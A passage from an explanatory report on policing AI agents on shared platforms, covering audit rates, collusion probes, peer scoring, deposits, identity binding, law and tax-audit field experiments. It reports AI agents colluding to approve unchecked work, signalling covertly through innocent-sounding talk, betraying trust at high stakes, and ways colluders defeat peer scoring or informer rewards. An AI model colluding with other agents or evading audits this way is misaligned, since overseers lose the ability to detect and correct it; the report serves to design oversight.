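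*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that agents all charging high prices form a cartel only if they would punish a member for undercutting the others. If they have merely misread the market, offering leniency to an agent that reports the others can't help, because there is no agreement to report.

Auditors may be able to detect secret agreements by looking inside the models. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In a blackjack game where one agent counted cards and tipped off another through innocent-sounding table talk, the probes detected the collusion almost perfectly. Claude Sonnet 5, checking the same talk for suspicious behaviour, labelled every game collusive. But *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) warns that a probe may be detecting the instruction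 to collude rather than the decision to collude, and recommends testing it on agents that received the same prompt but made different choices. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals, which the platform usually doesn't have.

### Scoring agents against one another

Agents can also help an auditor without confessing anything if the platform compares their reports. Suppose two agents inspect each delivery. Half the deliveries are faulty, and exactly one agent notices each fault. Both agents prefer to approve every delivery, and the platform can't inspect the goods itself.

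Bergemann and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show how the platform can check each agent's report against the other's. An agent that saw a fault knows that the other saw none, while an agent that saw no fault thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other saw none. The platform treats each report as a forecast of what the other agent will report, and scores it with a rule that rewards accuracy.

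| | Other reports no fault | Other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Report no fault | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Report a fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw no fault scores 0.56 on average by saying so and 0.33 by inventing one. An agent that saw a fault scores 1 by reporting it and 0.78 by hiding it. Honesty scores about 0.22 more in both cases. If hiding a fault brings a gain of 10, the platform has to multiply the scores by at least 45 to offset it.

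Bergemann and colleagues prove that large enough scores of this kind can make agents carry out any plan they are capable of, whatever they privately prefer. The proof assumes that agents with different private information also have different beliefs about the other agents, and that the designer knows those beliefs. It also assumes that the designer can set unlimited rewards and penalties, which a platform cannot do. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) adds that when agents meet repeatedly, the scoring must not change what they learn or how they behave later.

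Agents can defeat the scheme by colluding. In the example, honest agents score 0.67 on average, while two agents that agree never to report a fault score 0.78 each and get every delivery approved. Either one could score 1 by breaking the agreement, so the agreement depends on trust, as a cartel does.

Random checks may therefore work better without peer scoring. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compared plain spot checks with schemes that add peer scoring. With enough plain spot checks, honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the others do. The peer-scoring schemes it examined needed at least that many checks to make honesty more rewarding than coordinated laziness. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the result's assumptions already rule out any benefit from peer scoring. It still considers the result a potentially strong criticism, because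 agents can often agree on some easily observed signal, such as how tidy an invoice looks, and skip the real work.

Peer reports can help decide where to audit. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022) gives the example of someone who claims to be poor while a neighbour says otherwise. The authority audits when such reports disagree and punishes the liar. If this threat keeps everyone honest, the authority never has to carry out an audit. Colluding agents would match their reports, so the platform would still need some random audits.

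### False accusations and group penalties

Paying for reports encourages false ones. If the platform pays 100 for a confirmed report and its audits have a false alarm rate of 0.05, accusing an honest rival brings in 5 on average. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) proposes that informers pay a deposit, which they lose if the report proves invalid. Here a deposit of 5.3 is enough to offset that gain, and it also covers the cost of the audit. If the accuser would gain another 1,000 from its rival's suspension, the deposit has to be 58. Even with that deposit, an honest informer whose report the audit confirms 80% of the time would expect to earn about 68.

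Liu and colleagues also protect informers with a ring signature, which proves that a member of a group signed a message without revealing which one. In simulations and tests with physical machines, the scheme performed about as well as a system without collusion. Colluders could respond by requiring every member to post collateral, which it loses if it informs. In the cartel example, collateral of more than 89.5 would outweigh the gain from informing while the partner stays silent. Anonymity makes it hard to know whose collateral to keep, but in a cartel of two, the partner knows who informed.

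A platform can also penalise a whole group for one member's violation. Suppose each of ten agents pays 200 whenever an audit catches any of them. The violator's own expected penalty is still 10, so the rule adds no deterrence unless the others can stop the violation. If they can, preventing it saves each of them 10 on average, so the nine together would spend up to 90 on prevention. This could work well for agents that handle each other's output and notice mistakes the platform would miss.

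Group penalties punish honest agents more often. With a false alarm rate of 0.05, an honest agent on its own is wrongly penalized about every 320 days, while one in a group of ten honest agents is wrongly penalized about every 32 days. Group penalties also discourage reporting, because an agent that exposes a colleague is penalized too, so the platform would have to exempt the agent that reports.

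### How violations spread

Agents that don't know the audit rate may judge it by what happens to other agents. At the break-even rate, the platform catches 5% of violations. An agent that sees 20 violations has a 36% chance of seeing none punished, and may conclude that nobody checks. Agents may underestimate enforcement even more if the platform suspends those it catches, because only the uncaught ones remain to describe what happened to them. Publishing the penalties along with the number of audits would correct this.

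Unlike with congestion, where the real risk of being caught falls as violations increase, the real risk here stays at 5%, and violations spread because agents believe it is lower. Suppose agents copy tricks that seem to work, each violator passes its trick to one new agent every ten days, and violators stop when caught. A violator then lasts 20 days on average and recruits two others, so the trick spreads. To stop the growth, the platform has to cut the 20 days to 10 by auditing 12.5% of actions, twice the rate that deters an agent that knows the odds. Auditing the recent contacts of each agent it catches may be cheaper.

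Models of human crime have similar tipping points. *Coupled Ising models and interdependent discrete choices under social influence* (2011) describes a model by Campbell and Ormerod that divides people into criminals, people who would never commit a crime, and people who might. The last group is more easily tempted when crime is common. Under many conditions the model has both a low-crime and a high-crime equilibrium, and a small change in punishment or social conditions can abruptly change the amount of crime. Higher fines do not always reduce crime in the simulations of *Understanding recurrent crime as system-immanent collective behavior* (2013), which add the cost of inspection.

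AI agents don't automatically copy each other's violations. Cahyono replaced one member of each colluding pair with a new agent. After rewards stopped, the remaining colluder still accepted unchecked work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, but the new agent never did. When rewards continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 43 of 60 runs. Removing an offender therefore achieves little if its replacement has the same incentive.

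### When many agents are copies of one model

Suppose that 6,000 of the platform's 10,000 agents run the same model, which breaks a rule in 1% of its actions. At the usual audit rate, the platform would catch any particular copy about once in 2,000 days. But 375 of the day's 625 audits fall on copies of this model, and the chance that at least one of them finds a violation is 95%. The platform can therefore discover in a day that the model breaks the rule, which would take years if it audited only one copy. This works only to the extent that the copies behave alike. Their operators give them different instructions and tools, so the audits should cover many operators.

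The provider can then retrain the model and correct every copy at once. Luo and colleagues did this in the game where agents check each other's work. After 192 training runs, a pair of Qwen3.6-27B agents colluded in 1% of episodes, down from 65%. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted unchecked work in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% before training.

The result depended on what the training penalised. Rewarding correct verdicts would have encouraged collusion, because the partner's work was correct about 87% of the time. To prevent this, an extra penalty for accepting faulty work would have had to exceed 11 times the reward for a correct verdict, or 36 times if partners were right 95% of the time. Luo and colleagues instead penalised every acceptance without a complete log, whether or not the work was correct, so the penalty did not have to grow as the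 agents improved.

A platform that can't retrain a model can threaten to suspend it. But suspending 60% of its own agents would cost the platform so much that the model's provider may not believe the threat.

Penalising a single copy may not deter violations if the copies share a goal. Suppose one copy's violation brings a gain of 10 to each of 100 copies, or 1,000 in total, while the expected penalty is 10. For the expected penalty to match the total gain, the penalty on the violator would have to rise from 200 to 20,000. The platform could also charge all 100 copies 200 each, which has the same effect and is easier to collect if they have separate deposits. A group penalty makes sense here because the group behaves like one offender.

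Leniency can fail for a related reason. Two copies in the same position will tend to make the same choice, and an agent that knows this may compare only the outcomes where both stay silent or both confess. In the cartel table, each agent gains 10.5 if both stay silent and loses 35 on average if both confess, even with the reward. Confessing together becomes the better choice only if the reward exceeds 191, which is more than the fine of 170, so the pair could then make money by colluding and confessing. An agent that takes its partner's choice as given would still confess, and it is unclear which way AI models would reason. The platform could offer the deal to only one copy, chosen at random, so that the two no longer face the same choice.

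Idowu and colleagues recommend mixing models from different providers, since agents built on the same model are more likely to settle on the same collusive strategy without communicating. Mixing models may not be enough, since collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs when Cahyono paired a colluder with a newcomer running a different model and left the rewards unchanged.

Copies also fail together. If 10,000 independent agents each have a 1% chance of violating on a given day, the platform has about 100 violations every day. If they are all copies with a flaw that some event triggers on one day in a hundred, the average is the same, but most days have no violations and a few have 10,000. A month then has a 74% chance of passing without any violations. From that month's 18,750 clean audits, the platform would estimate a violation rate below 0.02%, when the long-run average is 1%. The platform has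 to watch for longer or test the model on unusual inputs, because auditing more actions per day would not correct the estimate.

When the flaw appears, the first few audits will reveal it, so the damage depends on how quickly someone reads them. If the platform suspends the model within an hour, about 420 violations cause 21,000 in damage, compared with 500,000 over a full day. A public draw held after the day's actions are logged would come too late, but the platform could hold one every hour.

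## Penalties and identification on agent platforms

So far the platform has charged every caught violator 200, but an AI agent usually owns nothing, so its operator pays. The charge changes the agent's later behaviour only if something connects the operator's loss to the agent's choices. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Australian government commissioned, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent faces no real consequences for breaking an organisation's standards of conduct.

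In the deterrence condition, *F* therefore includes only the part of the loss that influences whoever makes the decision. Suppose the operator loses 200, but the agent's training and instructions lead it to give that loss a tenth of the weight it gives to the gain. *F* is then 20, and the required audit rate rises from 6.25% to 62.5%. The operator can raise *F* toward 200 by switching to a more careful model or rewriting the instructions. Fines on operators deter mostly by prompting such changes, so they work best when operators can tell which models and instructions lead to violations.

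### What an agent or its operator can lose

Lower reward in training is the only penalty without an upper limit, and it puts the gain and the penalty in the deterrence condition in the same unit, points of reward. But only the provider can impose it. The platform can pass its audit findings to the provider, and the provider's next version may behave better, though the version already in use will behave as before.

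The platform itself can restrict an agent. Idowu and colleagues suggest cutting off its communication channels, its shared memory or some of its tools, or excluding it from the network, with tougher restrictions after repeated violations or when the evidence is stronger. A restriction can cost an agent at most the profit it would otherwise have made. If an agent earns 5 a day honestly, a ten-day suspension costs it 50.

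*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, also uses suspension to contain agents that have no memory of earlier penalties. Its sanctions start with warnings and limits on how fast an agent can act, and end with bans.

A suspension, unlike a fine, destroys the value of the work the agent would have done. With a false alarm rate of 0.05, the platform would have to audit 26.7% of actions for a ten-day suspension to deter violations. About 12% of honest agents would then be suspended at any time.

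An agent can also lose its reputation, if other agents check its record before dealing with it and the record stays attached to the same agent. This loss can't exceed the extra profit that a good record brings. Suppose a violation on the record costs an agent 1 a day for 60 days, or 60 in total. That penalty can deter a violation that gains the agent 10, but not one that gains it 100. Reid and colleagues describe last-mile betrayal, a strategy in which an agent builds trust and then breaks it when the stakes are highest.

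*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models a market in which reputation fades over time, so agents can't rely indefinitely on past good conduct, but the effect of bad conduct fades too. If an agent loses 1 on the first day after a violation and the daily loss shrinks by 10% each day, it loses only 10 in total. Because audits miss a fifth of violations, the expected loss is only 8 even if the platform audits every action, which is too little to deter a violation that gains the agent 10.

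Reputation also depends on honest feedback. Reid and colleagues report that language models give too much weight to praise when they combine reviews. Voluntary reports also miss many violations. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), which tests a scheme based on peer reports, suggests that platforms might occasionally require agents to review a randomly chosen peer in order to stay.

The table compares these penalties with a deposit and a fine.

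| What a caught violator loses | Value | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days of honest profit | 50 | 25% |
| Reputation worth 1 a day for 60 days | 60 | 20.8% |
| A deposit | 50 | 25% |
| All three | 160 | 7.8% |
| A fine that the operator pays in full | 200 | 6.25% |

Several modest penalties together can nearly replace one large fine. This is useful when each penalty is capped at a low level, but all of them depend on the violator being unable to leave.

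### Deposits and operators who cannot pay

A deposit ensures that the platform can collect the penalty. If operators have nothing else to lose, raising the deposit from 50 to 200 lowers the required audit rate from 25% to 6.25% and saves the platform 7,500 a day. At 5% annual interest, the larger deposits would cost the 10,000 operators a combined total of about 205 more a day.

But some operators don't have 200. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell analysed people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. They take too little care because they don't have to pay for harm beyond their assets. An operator can create the same problem deliberately by putting each agent in a separate company with an empty bank account.

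Requiring a deposit is one solution, but Shavell later noted that minimum asset requirements also exclude people who would have behaved well but have little money. Compulsory insurance lets them take part, but it weakens their incentive to be careful if the insurer can't see how careful they are. If an insurer pays the fine of 200 and raises the operator's later premiums by 30 in total, the penalty costs the operator 30, and the platform has to audit 41.7% of actions.

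The platform also has to keep the deposit until the audit results arrive. If that takes five days, an agent can break the rules every day and gain 50. At an audit rate of 25%, the platform has a 67% chance of catching it at least once, but can take only one deposit of 50, so the agent still gains about 16 on average. To prevent this, the platform could require a separate deposit for every action whose audit results are pending, which would tie up 250 per agent.

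### Starting again under a new name

Now suppose the platform takes no deposit and bans any agent it catches. The operator can register a replacement for 5, so a ban costs the operator about 5 if nothing else is at stake. Even if the platform audited every action, a violation would cost the operator 4 on average and bring in 10, so no audit rate would deter violations.

An operator who can buy a new identity cheaply can also shed a bad reputation, end a suspension early and escape an unpaid fine. Only the loss of a deposit can't be avoided this way, because the platform already holds the money. Identities can cost even less than 5. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a type of identifier for disposable agents that comes directly from a cryptographic key and needs no registration.

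One solution is to treat newcomers worse until they have established themselves. Friedman and Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that if newcomers accept this, people can cooperate even when new names cost little. If the platform kept the first 45 of every new agent's profits, replacing a banned agent would cost 50, as much as losing the deposit in the earlier example. Honest newcomers would also work for nine days without profit.

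Another solution is to attach the penalty to a person or company. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Reid and colleagues report that researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents each. If agents on the platform earned 5 a day and each owner had 88 of them, suspending them all for one day would cost the owner 440. An audit rate of about 2.8% would then be enough. But with a false alarm rate of 0.05, an honest owner would lose a day's profit about once a week.

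In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term "identity binding" for the link between an agent and a legal person. A trusted intermediary could keep that person's identity private and reveal it only when someone needs to seek compensation or take legal action. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes national infrastructure in China that hides the owner's identity from the businesses an agent deals with and discloses it only to a lawfully authorised authority.

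Chan and colleagues also propose agent IDs, which identify each running copy of an agent and can connect it to any sub-agents it creates. A banned agent then can't continue its work through a sub-agent that has no recorded violations. These measures don't stop a banned owner from registering under a relative's name, so a platform that relies on identity binding may also want to require a deposit.

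### How Ethereum takes deposits

The blockchain Ethereum has for years punished rule-breakers by taking money from their deposits. It relies on validators, computers that propose new blocks of transactions and vote on them. Each validator has to deposit at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. In a penalty called slashing, a validator loses part of its deposit and has to leave if it signs two different blocks for the same time slot or two contradictory votes.

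Slashing doesn't need random audits because the two signatures prove the violation, and anyone who finds them can submit them to the network. Nobody has to judge what the validator intended. Once someone has both signatures, detection is almost certain and false alarms are almost impossible.

Since the Pectra upgrade in May 2025, a slashed validator immediately loses 1/4,096 of its balance, or about 0.008 ether out of 32. About 18 days later, it loses a further percentage of its deposit, which is three times the percentage of all deposited ether that belonged to validators slashed over a period of about 36 days. Each slashed validator therefore loses about 3% of its deposit if slashed validators held 1% of all deposited ether, and its whole deposit if they held a third.

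The reasoning is that a single offender has often just run the same validator on two machines by mistake, while many offenders at once may be attacking the network. A platform that runs many copies of one model has a similar reason to worry most about violations that happen together. But Ethereum's formula would not deter isolated violations there, since 1/4,096 of a deposit of 50 is about 0.01. A platform that uses random audits would also have to estimate how many agents had broken the rules, because the audits would catch only a few of them.

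Most violations by AI agents don't leave evidence as clear as two contradictory signatures. If an agent falsely describes a defect as normal variation, someone has to examine the product or the correspondence. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for AI agents proposed in August 2025, provides a place to record the results. It has separate public registries for agents' identities, feedback, and independent checks of their work.

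ERC-8004 doesn't set penalties and leaves deposits and slashing to the services that do the checking. It warns that fake identities can inflate an agent's reputation. Its identities are transferable tokens, so someone could buy an agent with a good record and use it to cheat. The standard makes evidence easier to share, but the platform still has to decide how much evidence justifies a penalty and what the violator should lose.

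### What proposals for agent platforms leave open

The main proposals describe institutions in some detail but give few numbers. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. AI overseers monitor all activity and flag anything suspicious, automated systems gather evidence and can freeze accounts or transactions, and human experts handle only the most difficult or serious cases. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, expel them from the network, and possibly make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents.

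The paper doesn't specify an audit rate, since the first level is supposed to monitor everything. But an overseer that reads every record may still misjudge many of them, so a platform would need to randomly audit transactions the overseer approved to measure how many violations the first level misses.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Google DeepMind, is more specific about penalties. It proposes that an agent deposit a bond before it accepts a high-consequence task. If an independent AI overseer verifies that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the injured party or an insurance pool. This is better than paying it to the auditor, who would then profit from false alarms. Every agent, including any that other agents helped to create, would also need an identity linked to its legal owner.

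They don't say how large the bond should be, but the deterrence condition gives a minimum. At an audit rate of 5% and a detection probability of 0.8, the bond has to be 25 times the gain from cheating, so a task that offers a dishonest agent 10,000 would require a bond of 250,000. It would usually be cheaper to check every task of this kind. With the same detection probability, a bond of 12,500 would then be enough.

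Tomašev and colleagues also want to keep the conditions that trigger an intervention secret, because agents would otherwise stay just below the thresholds. The platform can keep secret which signs of suspicion lead to extra audits and still publish how many audits it carries out and what violators lose. Publishing the audit rate makes the threat of an audit believable.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes setting the penalty before work begins. Each task's contract would state how to verify the result and which penalties apply automatically if the agent breaches it. The contract would also protect the agent, for instance with compensation if the client cancels. If a task is too subjective or expensive to verify, the client should divide it into parts until each can be checked. This could raise the detection probability. With perfect detection, a deposit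 of 50 requires an audit rate of 20% instead of 25%. But an agent can deliver a correct result by forbidden means, so the contract has to cover the method too.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes letting agents without assets pledge their reputation as collateral for a loan. If an agent doesn't repay the loan, its reputation suffers. This may deter agents that expect to need more loans from defaulting, but it doesn't compensate the lender.

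Chan and colleagues propose certificates for an agent's properties, such as the tools it can use or how it handles sensitive information. If customers insist on certificates, losing one could be a penalty, but the paper leaves open when a certificate should be revoked. Certifiers also need audits because they may be incompetent or dishonest, as Chan and colleagues warn. TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them, and a study the paper cites found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

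The Australian framework is most useful for working out who can impose a penalty. It distinguishes three situations. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can stop any of them. If several organisations share a platform, their agreement can require them to share records, take part in joint tests and accept a procedure for disputes. On the open internet, nobody can make an agent identify itself or accept a penalty.

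Reid and colleagues say that technical standards for agent identities already exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues them. They compare this with website security, where the free service Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem. Even with such an issuer, when an identity stops being valid, it would be hard to tell everyone who might check it. Short-lived identities reduce that problem but are awkward for agents that run for months. Reid and colleagues found no reputation system in use that both resists fake identities and encourages negative reports.

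The paper suggests that a platform shared by several organisations delay making transactions final, so that people have time to intervene, but it doesn't recommend audit rates or deposits. The delay can also make audits more effective. If the platform can cancel a fraudulent payment before the agent's operator receives it, the violator loses the gain as well as the deposit. With a deposit of 50 and a gain of 10, the penalty rises from 50 to 60, and the required audit rate falls from 25% to 20.8%.

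### Who pays under present law

A court or regulator can reach assets that a platform cannot, but only if someone can show who was responsible. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders it anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

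Google's Agent Payments Protocol can record the limits that a user approved and what each company saw, but it doesn't determine who bears a loss. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require evidence that connects the records of all the companies involved.

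The European Union's AI Act divides duties among the companies that provide a model, those that build a system from it and those that deploy the system. Fines for breaching many of these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents may not count as high-risk. The EU has also delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

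British regulators addressed operators' responsibility for AI agents in a joint statement on 30 October 2026, while American state laws on advanced AI focus on developers. From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026), which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

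Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). These are regular audits of companies, not random checks of what their agents do. A developer could pass one even if a shop owner's agent sends false invoices, so neither law replaces a platform's own audits and penalties.

When many agents contribute to the same harm, it is harder to decide whom to penalise. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that penalties for bad outcomes weaken in large groups because no single agent's contribution is decisive. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends treating a coordinated group as one accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation. A victim could then claim compensation without proving which agent did what, but someone would still have to supply the group's assets.

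When a flaw in a model causes violations, fining the provider may work better than fining operators. In the earlier example of 6,000 agents running one flawed model, the platform catches about three of the model's 60 violations each day. If operators pay the fines of 200, each one loses an average of 0.1 a day, too little to make most of them look for a better model. If the provider pays, it loses 600 a day and has a good reason to correct the flaw. When an operator's own instructions cause violations, the operator should pay, because the provider may not know about them.

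## What field experiments on tax and regulation found

The audit rates so far come from calculations that assume violators weigh the gain against the expected penalty. Governments have tested how people and firms respond in practice by choosing at random whom to audit or whom to warn of an audit. A warning can change what people do before the audit, and an audit can change what they do in later years. Only the response to a warning directly tests the deterrence condition, which concerns people who have not yet decided whether to break the rule.

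### Warning people in advance

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax office thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent random members of both groups letters threatening an audit. Some letters said that an audit was certain, and others said that half the recipients would be audited. Both kinds of letter raised self-reported income, and the certain threat raised it more. Neither affected income that employers and banks had already reported to the tax office.

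In an earlier experiment, in 1995, Minnesota told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, found that people with low and middle incomes then reported more income than a control group, especially if they had more opportunity to cheat. But the income reported by high earners fell sharply compared with the control group.

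Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that high earners treat an audit as a negotiation. If they expect to settle between their own figure and the auditor's, it makes sense to start low. An operator could likewise claim a refund of 100 when 50 is due and settle for 70. A platform can prevent this by basing the penalty on the original claim and not bargaining over it.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested a much larger change in the audit rate for officials in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, a random group of villages learned that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug samples out of the roads and checked local prices and wages to estimate what each road had actually cost. In villages with the usual audit rate, 27.7% of the reported spending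 was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced this share by about eight percentage points. The threat itself seems to have caused the reduction, since villages that the auditors visited only after construction improved as much as those they also visited during it.

Even so, almost 20% of the money went missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which do not prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so they mainly had to fear the public meeting where the auditors read out their findings. Olken estimates that only about 6% went missing where the village head faced an election within two years.

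The detection probability in the deterrence condition must therefore be the probability that an audit finds enough evidence to impose the penalty. If the platform's audits detect 80% of violations but yield enough evidence to penalize only 10%, the required audit rate is 50%, rather than the 6.25% that would be enough if every detected violation could be penalized.

Officials also seem to have switched to a kind of corruption that the auditors did not check. In villages where an audit was certain, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road. Olken finds corruption a more likely explanation than officials hiring relatives to improve the work. A platform that audits only invoices may similarly push agents towards cheating on refunds.

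Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the spending themselves. Inviting them to accountability meetings raised attendance by about 40% but had little effect on missing money overall. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that participation reduced missing spending, but only in villages where an audit was not certain. A platform that already audits heavily may therefore gain little from also asking agents to watch one another.

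### How people behave after an audit

Britain's tax office randomly audits about 0.04% of the people who file their own tax returns each year, and audits another 2.8% because something looks suspicious. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) compared about 53,000 people selected for random audits with similar people who were not. Of those audited, 36% had underpaid. The average audit raised about £830 directly, and over the next five years the people audited paid an average of £1,230 more than they would have otherwise.

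Only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour, and they did so whether or not they received a penalty. How long the change lasted depended on the type of income. The effect on reported pensions was still at 80% of its peak six years later, while the effects on self-employment income and dividends were close to zero after three years.

Advani and colleagues conclude that audits work mainly by giving the tax office information. A pension hardly changes from year to year, so once an audit establishes its size, a lower figure the next year looks suspicious. A sole trader's income can easily fall by half, so last year's audit is little help in judging this year's return. If audits instead worked by making people more afraid of getting caught, the effect should fade at the same rate for every type of income.

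American audits have an even longer effect. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) followed people for up to 14 years after random audits. A 2023 draft by Boning and colleagues puts the extra tax at about $300 a year, compared with the $1,026 the average audit initially raised. The total over 14 years, with later payments discounted by 3% a year, is 3.2 times the initial revenue. The effect fades faster for business owners, which fits the information explanation.

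Counting this later revenue, an extra dollar spent on audits brings in about $5 from people with below-median incomes and more than $12 from those in the top tenth. These estimates assume that, per dollar collected, ordinary audits change later behaviour as much as random ones do.

Later revenue also makes it easier for an auditor to keep auditing when violations are rare. In the inspection game, the platform recovered 40 from each catch, so audits paid for themselves only when at least 12.5% of actions were violations. If each catch also brought in 1.5 times that amount over the following years, as in Britain, it would be worth 100 in total, and the equilibrium violation rate would fall to 5%. With the American multiple of 3.2, the rate would be about 3%.

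Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) report that an American tax audit costs an average of $6,418 in person and $564 by post. Boning and colleagues found that wages for the hours auditors spend on cases make up about 20% of the cost of in-person audits. The rest goes on overheads such as management, buildings and technology. In-person audits also cost the audited taxpayer about $3,200 in time, fees and trouble, roughly half of what the government spends. If the same ratio held on the platform, its 625 daily audits would cost agents another 1,250 a day, even if they had done nothing wrong.

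### Do people cheat more just after an audit?

In some laboratory experiments, students paid less tax immediately after an audit. Psychologists call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers in the First World War who hid in fresh craters because they thought a shell was unlikely to land in the same place twice. The students may likewise have thought another audit was unlikely, which is a mistake if audits are drawn independently, or those who had just paid a penalty may have wanted to win their money back.

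Advani and colleagues found no such effect in field data on British taxpayers, including those whose returns were correct. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Choo and others, which used real taxpayers instead of students and found no drop in compliance either.

The timing may explain part of the difference. Students in a laboratory usually learn the result of an audit before their next decision. A British audit ends on average 14 months after the taxpayer files the return, so most people have already filed another return by then. Laboratory experiments also leave out much of what a tax office learns from an audit and can use later. The British results are averages, so a few taxpayers may still cheat more after an audit, but the improvement among others outweighs this.

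Public officials also behave better after audits, though the improvement is smaller. Brazil used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit on how they spent federal money, so researchers could compare places with and without an earlier audit. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. The sample covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary by the Brazilian institute IDP.

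Avis and colleagues estimate that most of the reduction in corruption came from politicians' fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. The audits had less effect on the bureaucrats who worked for these politicians. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that management improved only temporarily, and only in very corrupt municipalities.

### More inspections or more honest ones

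Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran two experiments on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. In one, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the regulator raised the number of inspections to the legal minimum for a random half of 960 factories. These factories became more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but their average pollution did not fall significantly.

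The regulator imposed costly penalties mainly on extreme polluters, which it was already good at finding. The extra inspections were random, so they mostly found ordinary violations that brought a warning at worst. In the deterrence condition, the regulator doubled *p* for violations whose *F* was close to zero.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment that changed the auditors' incentives instead. Gujarat required many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, which gave the auditor a reason to report low pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%, so the audits detected at most about 12% of these violations. If its auditors were that lenient, the platform would have to audit about 42% of actions to deter violations.

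Experimenters randomly chose a group from 473 factories, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. The changes were made together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, but it does show that better audits can reduce violations even if the number of audits stays the same.

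### Why most people pay tax when audits are rare

Sandmo pointed out that most people comply although audits are rare, and the British figures show how large this puzzle is. Someone who evades £100 of tax keeps the money if the tax office misses it, and otherwise repays it with a penalty of at most another £100. Evasion is therefore profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is at least 50%, about 18 times the actual audit rate. Yet nearly two thirds of the people audited had not underpaid.

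One reason is third-party reporting, such as employers' reports of wages, which lets a computer find a false figure without an audit. Advani and colleagues compare what auditors found in Denmark and Britain.

| Type of income | Share of income hidden, Denmark | Share hidden, Britain | Non-compliant recipients, Denmark | Non-compliant recipients, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employment | 14.9% | 26.1% | 44.9% | 58.7% |
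| Dividends | 2.3% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Employment | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 28.5% |

People hide much more of the income that only they report than of income that others also report. Kleven and colleagues therefore argue that most Danes pay their taxes because they are unable to cheat, not unwilling. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* cites a study that fits this explanation, in which American audits raised reported self-employment income by 7.5% but reported wages by only 0.4%.

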